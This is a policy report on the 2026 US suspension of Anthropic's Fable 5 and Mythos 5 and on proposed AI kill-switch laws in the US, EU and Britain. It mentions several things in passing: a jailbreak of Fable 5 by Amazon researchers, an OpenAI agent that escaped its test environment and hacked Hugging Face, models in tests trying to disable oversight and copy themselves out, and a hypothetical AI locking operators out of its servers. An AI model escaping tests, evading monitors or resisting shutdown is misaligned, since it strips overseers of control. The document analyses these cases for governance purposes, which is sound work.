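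The letter of 26 June dropped nationality as a criterion. The listed institutions could give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees as well as their American ones, so Anthropic only had to check which institution an account belonged to. This suggests that nationality was never essential to what the government wanted.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the worldwide effect was deliberate, and that officials used export law to take Fable 5 off the market, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. The unnamed official's remarks fit this account, since a model that had to be "locked down" was presumably dangerous in American hands too. But officials may not have known what Anthropic could check. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis accepts that the order may have been disproportionate but sees no deliberate "kill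 switch" against Europe.

### Wordings that Anthropic could have carried out

An order that used traits Anthropic could observe would have left more people with access.

| Wording | How Anthropic could have applied it | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| By country | Refuse requests from IP and billing addresses outside the United States, or in named countries | Foreign nationals in the United States, people abroad with VPNs, and American attackers |
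| By account type | Allow only institutions on an approved list | Misuse by someone at an approved institution |
| By function | Block requests that use the reported technique | The few attempts that get past the filter, and any new technique |

Blocking the models by country was probably possible that same night. In 2023 OpenAI cut off visitors from Italy a day after the Italian order. Blocking every country except the United States would still have taken the models from British hospitals and Canadian programmers. But Lutnick had cited a regulation about military intelligence in a set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, and blocking only those countries would have left the models available to America's allies.

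On 26 June the government limited access by account type. This kind of limit works best for a product like Mythos 5, which only a few organisations use. An approved list for Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, would have shut out nearly everyone, including small firms with no contacts in Washington.

The limit by function eventually replaced the suspension. According to Anthropic, the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. The classifier took about two weeks to develop, so it was not available on the first night. A cruder filter might have been available then, but Amazon's prompts resembled ordinary code review, and blocking everything like them could have made the model much less useful to programmers.

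The best wording for the order depends on the danger. If officials feared that China would learn from the models, a limit by country or account makes sense. If they feared the jailbreak, nationality was a poor criterion. The order as written would have cut off a French hospital but not American criminals, who can type the same prompt as foreign ones.

Any of these orders could also have had an end date. The Conseil d'État allowed a complete block of TikTok only for as long as officials needed to find a narrower measure. Fable 5 was offline for roughly that long, but the phrase "until further notice" did not guarantee that limit, and the official who spoke to Axios had said the order's end depended on the security of the government's own systems.

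### What the suspension cost

Nobody appears to have published a sound estimate of the loss. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic lists the June restrictions among the government actions that could hurt its business, and warns that similar ones could happen again and damage its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the June passage gives no figure, and that the warning of possible "material revenue losses" concerns the Pentagon dispute that began in February. Anthropic also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on AI safety, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of actual harm.

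Anthropic's revenue gives a rough upper limit on its direct loss. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* puts the company's annualised revenue in May at $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. If Anthropic had earned nothing for 19 days, it would have lost about $2.4 billion. The direct loss must have been far smaller, because every older model kept running. Subscribers were also due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, so Anthropic lost no usage fees from them for the first ten days.

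The revenue trend does not show the loss either. Webull's *Anthropic's IPO* cites a Financial Times report that growth slowed in June. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds a slowdown in the third quarter, when both models were available again. Before the order, Anthropic had told investors that annualised revenue would pass $50 billion by the end of July. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter from Weiss Ratings, puts the July figure above $65 billion. Revenue might have been higher still without the suspension, but there is no comparable company that kept its models online to measure the difference against.

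Investors' reactions reflect fear of future orders more than lost sales. A contract that tracked Anthropic's value before it listed fell 3.7%, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. A fall of that size in the company's latest valuation of $965 billion would be $36 billion, about 15 times the upper limit on lost revenue. But traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, so a few nervous traders could have moved the price.

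FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares one forecaster's predictions before and after the order. The median forecast of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the pessimistic forecast of its market value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The chance of a listing before late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast, so the suspension evidently caused no long delay.

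The evidence from customers consists of complaints. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion, which makes software for lawyers, argued in its lawsuit that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* says the model had been available for only about three days. Legion must have managed without the model the week before, and the company had an interest in describing the harm as large.

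Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight in the middle of vital research. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the order hurt the people who defend computer systems. This is plausible for users of Mythos 5, who were trying to find flaws before attackers did. If an attacker exploited a flaw that these users would otherwise have found during those two weeks, the harm could be considerable, but it would be almost impossible to trace to the order.

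The cloud companies that resell the models lost sales for longer than Anthropic did because their access came back later. These companies included Amazon, whose report had led to the order.

### Measuring the loss against the fallback

West's formula, applied to Fable 5, would greatly overstate the loss, because most customers could use Opus 4.8 instead. The loss is the difference between what people could do with the suspended model and what they could do with the fallback, plus the cost of switching:

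> loss = days × (value of work with the suspended model − value of work with the fallback) + cost of switching

Suppose a software firm gets $2,000 worth of work a day from Fable 5 and would get $1,600 worth from Opus 4.8. Switching to Opus and back takes an engineer 20 hours at $100 an hour.

> lost work: 19 × ($2,000 − $1,600) = $7,600
>
> switching: 20 × $100 = $2,000
>
> total: $9,600

Counting all of the firm's work with Fable 5 as lost would give $38,000, about four times as much.

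The firm also pays less for the older model. FutureSearch puts the price of Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), against $25 for Opus. If the firm uses 10 million tokens a day, its daily bill falls from $500 to $250, and it saves $4,750 over the 19 days. This reduces its loss from $9,600 to $4,850. Anthropic loses the same $4,750 in revenue, less whatever it saves on computing. Adding Anthropic's lost revenue to the full $9,600 would count the $4,750 twice.

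The estimated loss depends mostly on how good the fallback model is. If Opus 4.8 did the firm's work just as well, the firm would lose only the $2,000 cost of switching. If no other model could do the work at all, the loss would approach $38,000. Most users of Fable 5 were probably near the low end, and some users of Mythos 5 near the high end.

Switching costs are also easy to underestimate. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to find every tool that calls the suspended models, including those that automatically adopt the newest one, and to check whether contracts or industry rules require them to test a replacement first. A bank might need weeks to do this. In June, many customers had barely started using Fable 5 and could return to what they had used on Monday, so the episode is a poor guide to the cost of suspending a model that firms have relied on for a year.

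Some of the cost continued after the order ended. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the model was more restricted than before. If the classifier sent 5% of the example firm's work to Opus 4.8, the firm would get $20 less value a day. After 380 days, this narrow restriction, which has no end date, would have cost the firm as much as the complete suspension did, $7,600 of lost work.

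### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. The department had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

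American export law covers technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Whether this applies to Fable 5 depends on what, if anything, a user receives. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights:** These are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.
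- **The answers:** The law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A translated letter would not.
- **Access to the running model:** Export controls have not traditionally applied to software that foreigners use over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law fell short.

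The first two theories are stronger, and both lead to a narrower order than Lutnick's, either a limit on certain staff or a limit by function. Only the third clearly supports cutting off every foreign user. The government could argue that when the filters fail, blocking all access is the only way to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. Its legal case would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides dispute.

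Before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written afterwards, is more sceptical. The department has said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. It might reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training on huge numbers of its answers. But the rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also calls it odd that Lutnick applied a regulation about certain countries' military intelligence to every foreigner.

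Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that no existing export control covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. It made the tests voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system. Transformer argues that the suspension created one anyway, because it showed that the government would force a model it considered too dangerous off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Sobhan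 (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI had been asked to limit the release.

The description is fair, though in an ordinary licensing system applicants are also told what they must do to get a licence. Lutnick explained in his letter how to apply, but not what would satisfy him. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that the two sides settled the dispute through private letters, without a published standard for what had triggered or ended the order. Just Security suggests that the department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models face similar restrictions.

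The settlement covered more than the jailbreak. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and significant computing power. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and the company may have offered much of it willingly, but it negotiated while its two best products were offline. Italy's Garante also had leverage over OpenAI in 2023, but it published its demands, so outsiders could judge whether they related to the problem.

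A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American models if Washington seemed able to switch them off. French politicians urged Europeans to support domestic companies such as Mistral. Neither the lost contracts nor the gains to foreign rivals can be measured yet.

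The Center for Data Innovation also warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses in their models if disclosure leads to a recall. Amazon told the government about a flaw and lost a product it was selling, so the next reseller that finds a flaw will have a commercial reason to tell only the developer.

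## Laws and bills that let governments suspend AI models

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it relied on export law because Congress had never passed a statute for taking an AI model offline. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would create that power. British members of parliament had already proposed a similar power, which their government opposes. The European Commission has been able to use its own version since August 2026.

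### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. The bill would give the powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at current American cloud prices. Because the test uses current prices, a system can stop being covered as computing gets cheaper. For example, a 17% fall in prices would exclude a system that took $120 million of computing power to develop.

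The bill covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new company is therefore exempt until at least the January after it first earns that much in a year, however dangerous its model is. An established company would already qualify through its older models, so the bill would probably cover its newest one from the day of release. It is less clear whether the bill covers a company that only publishes weights for download.

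CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds may change. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would also decide which incidents the bill covers, but the bill's text does not give it that responsibility.

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to issue rules on what companies must be able to do. A covered company would need the ability to stop a model from producing answers, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also lists throttling among the required abilities and describes a graduated response that matches the severity of the incident. Under the bill's text, however, CISA would only have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as throttling a model, disabling one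 function or moving users to an earlier version, and could decide against all of them.

The Secretary may use the emergency power after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary may then order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators and, as far as practicable, notify users and business customers of the order and how it affects them. CISA must check that the company has complied, and the Secretary must report to Congress.

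"Proportionate" has a narrower meaning in the bill than in human rights law. The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, whereas the four-step test also requires comparing the order with less restrictive alternatives and with the losses it causes. Under the bill's wording, a full shutdown might be proportionate to a very serious incident even if disabling one function would end the danger. A judge could interpret the word to include a necessity requirement, but American courts do not routinely apply the four-step test, so officials would have little idea in advance how narrow an order has to be.

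A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who also issued the order, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is denied if there is no decision by then. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The text sets no deadline for the court. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. In that time a petition could have failed, but the court probably could not have reached a full judgment. The judges could presumably pause an order while they considered it, and for most companies this would be the only step fast enough to matter.

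Companies that broke the law would face fines of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine is about 16% of the $129 million a day that Anthropic was earning in May 2026. If an order stopped all of a company's models, paying the fine could cost less than obeying. Open defiance is unlikely, because the Attorney General could also go to court to enforce the order and few companies would want to fight an emergency order in public, but the fine adds little pressure on the largest developers.

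Another clause excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could therefore avoid a fine by repairing the software within that time, although the sponsors probably had minor lapses in mind.

### Which incidents would count

The Secretary could act only after one of the following had happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

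- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include altering its own safety restrictions, gaining access to its own weights, or disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure is involved.

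The bill sets a minimum level of harm only for unintended conduct. An AI agent that hid a failed software test from the program checking its work would have concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism, so it could arguably trigger the power without harming anyone. The word "proportionate" would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

The sponsors' leading example is a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. In July 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and hacked into the platform. According to Roll Call, the agent combined GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that measured models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt complex attacks.

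The breach probably would not be a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes testing and covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

The model's unreleased status is probably the smaller obstacle. Under the text, a company is covered only if it offers a system to others, but the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of the computing that went into it. OpenAI sells access to other models, so an unreleased one would seem to qualify if it was expensive enough to train.

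The testing exclusion is more difficult. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, since its own staff had set the agent to work on hacking. The Secretary could reply that the test ended when the agent left its environment. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the Secretary because it requires a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so a court could rule for either side.

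Even if the exclusion did not apply, the breach would have to match one of the four descriptions. Loss of control is the most likely match, since OpenAI presumably did not intend an attack on a real company. But OpenAI did intend the agent to hack, so its lawyers could also argue that it had not lost control.

The sponsors had apparently settled the bill's wording before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the poor fit. The copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the bill as coming days after the disclosure, and the breach may have influenced the bill's timing and publicity.

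Excluding testing is reasonable because the companies that look hardest for dangerous behaviour find the most of it, and they would look less hard if any discovery could lead to a shutdown. Congress could protect testing and still cover a breach like this one by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

Lieu's office also claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the June suspension, when officials "had to awkwardly use an export law". That case fits the bill's terms even less well. Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but the model did what its users asked, and nobody reported that it had resisted a shutdown, killed anyone or pursued a goal of its own. The government could argue that a jailbroken model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the known examples came from research, which might well count as structured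 testing.

The bill does not repeal or limit the Commerce Department's export powers. If the new law did not cover another jailbreak, officials could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received. They might also prefer the letter when both laws applied, because it does not require a covered incident or a report to Congress.

Deliberate misuse by people is a wider gap. In the earlier hypothetical case, 300 accounts use a chatbot's agent function to break into hospitals. The attackers control the system throughout, so there is probably no loss of control. The Secretary might have to wait until the attacks had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage, and would then have to show that the developer or operator had not intended the system's conduct.

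### What the bill leaves out

An order under the bill could last indefinitely, because the bill sets no maximum duration, no deadline for the Secretary to review the order and no conditions the company can meet to have it lifted. India's rules limit each internet suspension to 15 days, and the Conseil d'État allows a complete block only until officials can arrange a narrower one. Either kind of limit would work in this bill.

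The bill does not require the Secretary to publish the order or the reasons for it. The company's duty to notify users partly makes up for this, because an order that affects millions of people cannot stay secret once they have been told. But the notice has to cover only the order and its effects. The Secretary reports the reasons to Congress, with no deadline, and the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information requests. A business that lost a model it relied on might learn within hours that the government was responsible but still not know why months later.

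The text would not entitle anyone to compensation, even if the Secretary's determination turned out to be wrong. Economic damage of $100 million from an AI system can justify an order, but the Secretary does not have to estimate how much damage the order itself would do. At Anthropic's May 2026 revenue rate, stopping all of its models for one day could have cost the company more than $100 million in revenue, before counting any losses to customers.

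Only the covered company can use the bill's petition and court review. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have to find another legal route, and the government would probably argue that Congress had meant the company's appeal to be the only one. But the company may decide not to sue because it wants government contracts or approval for its next model. TikTok, for example, did not take part in the New Caledonia case. A rule like the one in *Cengiz* would allow suits by customers who depend on a model for their work, but not by everyone with an account.

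The bill protects critical infrastructure at the wrong stage. When CISA writes the rules on technical capability, it must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require that dependent operations can move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The clause on emergency orders requires neither. Suppose an electricity company uses a model to diagnose network faults. CISA's rules might require the developer to keep an older version ready, but the Secretary could still order an immediate shutdown without checking whether the company had switched to it. Officials would probably consider this in practice, but adding one sentence to the bill would oblige them to.

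A company has 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. If the Secretary depends on that report, two weeks could pass before anyone in government considers an order.

### Status in Congress and the effect on state laws

In late November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be a better-placed sponsor, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the House from January.

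The AI Kill Switch Act overrides state law only on the disclosure of companies' information, so a state could pass its own suspension law. A developer might then face orders from more than one government about the same model. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on advanced AI from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws if they are more protective. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than federal standards.

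### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act works more like the rules for unsafe consumer products. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the company behind a general-purpose model comply with its obligations, reduce a risk of large-scale harm (a "systemic risk" in the act), or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.41 billion, equal to about 70 days of the maximum American fine.

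The Commission may use the article where "necessary and appropriate", and its AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the company, so the article is not really an emergency power. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Italy's Garante reached a similar settlement with OpenAI in 2023, but only after its order led the company to withdraw ChatGPT.

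The Commission can ask for compliance or safety measures that leave the model on the market, and a company can object that a stricter measure is not "necessary", as Article 93 requires. A restriction would apply to the EU market, so people elsewhere could keep using the model unless the company withdrew it worldwide. But Article 93 sets no maximum duration, provides no compensation, and gives ordinary users no appeal of their own.

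The product safety terms "withdrawal" and "recall" suit hosted models better than models with downloadable weights. Withdrawing a product normally means shops stop selling it, while a recall also covers products people have already bought. A company that hosts its own model can do both within hours. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a withdrawal may stop further official downloads, but a recall would depend on each of them deleting their copy.

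### Britain's refusal of a last-resort power

The British proposal began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, proposed it with the support of 11 others. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also supported it and backs the American bill. Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed the amendment.

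The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system running in a data centre, or of the data centre itself. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer system and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

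This trigger covers misuse better than the American one because it applies whether or not the AI acts autonomously. It also lets the minister act on a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe instead of waiting for deaths. In the hospital example, a British minister could act once the break-ins threatened health services across the country.

The amendment is weaker on scope. It does not require the minister to try stopping the AI system itself before closing a data centre. A data centre can hold the servers of many unrelated businesses, so closing one to stop a single AI system could cut them off too, as Turkey's block of Google Sites did to unrelated websites.

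The proposal has stronger provisions for scrutiny. Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take steps to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises, which would reveal a broken shutdown mechanism before it was needed. After a shutdown, they would have to investigate and fix the cause before reopening, so operators would at least know what ending the shutdown required.

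The High Court could cancel or change the minister's requirements and award compensation. But on a close reading, the amendment attaches the right to these remedies to a separate enforcement power, which applies when the minister believes an operator has committed an offence by breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order at once might therefore have a weaker claim to compensation than one the minister had to shut down by force.

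Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it damaged national infrastructure.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). This is partly right. Britain has no company of its own that develops general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Closing a British data centre would not stop a model that also runs in Virginia. But the amendment's supporters were not proposing to turn off AI in general, and the power could work if an attack depended on one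 system in one British building.

The government has meanwhile sought powers over AI and technology suppliers that stop short of a shutdown. A week before the refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister direct providers of essential services to stop using a particular supplier's goods or services. The amendments do not mention AI, but "services" could presumably include access to a model.

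This approach gives the direction to the customer instead of the developer. If ministers distrusted a foreign model, they could tell electricity companies to stop using it, wherever its servers were, while students and small businesses carried on. The direction would not stop an attacker from using the model. It must be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must normally consult the customer and the supplier first. It must name the supplier and give reasons, unless national security prevents it. It does not have to include an end date, and the minister may order those involved to keep it secret.

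The government went further with a new amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates to 19 October. The article says the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, apparently writing about the same clause, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left members of both houses little time to examine it.

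The table compares the three powers aimed at the model or the place where it runs.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 | British amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission | A government minister |
| When | After a covered incident | Where necessary and appropriate | On reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
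| Narrowest measure named | Suspending an account, user or pattern of use | Steps to comply with the act or reduce a systemic risk | Shutting down one AI system |
| Maximum duration | None | None | None, but the operator must fix the cause before reopening |
| Public reasons | No duty. A report goes to Congress | No duty in the article | Report to Parliament within seven days |
| Who can appeal | The company, to the Secretary and a federal court | The company, to the EU courts | The operator, to the High Court, at least against enforcement action |
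| Compensation | None | None | The High Court may award it in the same cases |
| Status in late 2026 | In committee | Enforceable since 2 August | Opposed by the government |

### The arguments for and against

The events of June are the best argument for the American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Small Wars Journal summarises Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules on when to use it. If officials are going to suspend models anyway, a law that requires a finding, notice to users and a route to court is better than an unexplained letter. But the bill would still let the government use the export route in cases like June's, which weakens the argument.

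They also argue that nobody should run a powerful AI system without being able to stop it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no American law guarantees this ability. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, says advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The requirement might change little for ordinary hosted models, since Anthropic took two of them offline within hours. It could matter more for agents that work inside a company, like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The capability rules don't exclude testing, so they might do more about that breach than the emergency power would.

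Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The office says the poll asked about the technical ability, so the result does not show how many people want a cabinet secretary to decide when companies use it. Congress could require that ability without giving the government power to order its use, or it could let a court order a shutdown on the Secretary's application. Someone who trusts the shutdown technology but not the officials who would control it could reasonably support either option.

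The critics' case depends largely on whether officials can be trusted. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question by giving the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult two officials in the same administration. That arrangement would have given Anthropic little reassurance in June, when it was already in a dispute with the president. Miner's finding that Indian governments impose more shutdowns where the ruling party has less support is a reason to worry about political use of the power, although it concerns electoral districts rather than AI companies.

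The text is less clear about what an order would shut off. It refers to shutting down "such technology" without mentioning copies that cloud companies run under their own contracts. An order addressed to the developer might leave those copies running, or the developer might tell its resellers to stop everything to be safe.

Some opponents think a kill switch would make disasters more likely. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to the developer would then achieve nothing unless the developer had a separate way to cut the power or the network, and the bill's requirement to be able to "shut down" a system could be a reason to build one. The more practical danger is that an attacker could take control of the shutdown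 mechanism and cut off hospitals and businesses without breaking into any of them. CISA would therefore have to set security standards for the switch as well as for the model.

A suspension power could also do harm before anyone uses it, if developers delay releases in countries where they fear an order. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of model releases came later to Britain than to the United States or never came at all, compared with 11% for the EU. These figures are weak evidence about suspension powers, because they also reflect other regulation and companies' commercial priorities, and Britain had no suspension power when the research appeared. But they suggest that developers are already willing to delay or skip some markets, and a smaller country that threatens to suspend a foreign model has less leverage if the developer can launch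 elsewhere first.

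## How narrowly an AI service can be switched off

The bills and powers of 2026 mostly don't specify which part of an AI service an order would stop. Engineers could stop much smaller parts than governments have asked for so far. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the software that lets an AI system act down to the hardware and buildings it runs on. The table applies that idea to a commercial AI service.

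| What to stop | Who controls it | What else stops | Danger it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, or every account with a certain pattern of use | The developer or a reseller | Little, unless many people share the account | An attacker the company can identify |
| One function, such as running code | The developer | Everyone's honest use of the function | Misuse that depends on the function |
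| One model version | The developer, and anyone else who runs copies | Whatever the fallback can't do | A flaw in that version that its safeguards don't contain |
| A provider's whole interface | The developer or a cloud reseller | Every model and product behind it | A break-in at the provider, or harm that nobody has traced to one model |
| A network address | Telecom operators and hosting companies | Other services at the same address | An attacker at a known address, or a foreign provider that ignores orders |
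| A chip | The data centre's operator | Other work on the chip | A rogue copy on known hardware |
| A data centre | Its operator | Every other customer's work there | A system at one site that nobody can stop through software |
| The power supply | The electricity company or grid operator | The whole site, once its backup power runs out | An operator who can't or won't act |

The order from narrow to broad is only approximate. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that every level has precise and blunt options, so disconnecting one chip can affect far fewer people than withdrawing a model version. Disconnecting one chip may also achieve less, because a large commercial service runs on many chips and can move the work to another.

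Some steps are even narrower than disabling a function. An AI agent works on a task for minutes or hours, using passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won’t Solve the Rogue AI Problem* (2026) lists the options of ending a single agent's session, cancelling its keys, restricting its network access or removing particular permissions. In the hypothetical case of the chatbot that 300 accounts use to attack hospitals, the company could stop agents from logging in to outside computers but still let them write and run programs.

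Stopping the model may not end the harm. Hugging Face had to cancel stolen credentials and rebuild compromised systems after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. A shutdown would have stopped the agents, but anyone who had the stolen credentials could still have used them.

Narrow orders also require more information. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to establish where an incident comes from, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not publicly connect the break-in to its own systems for several days. Until someone made that connection, the government would not have known which company to order to stop.

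Chips could have their own off switch. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described one version to Hall, in which each chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among several data-centre controls, along with limits on the connections between chips. Chip switches would work even on copies that the developer has lost control of, but a chip cannot distinguish a translation from a cyberattack, so the switch would stop both. A fault in the system that sends the messages could also stop thousands of healthy services at once. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, adds that American and foreign customers would worry that the US government could turn off their computers.

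### Cutting the power to a data centre

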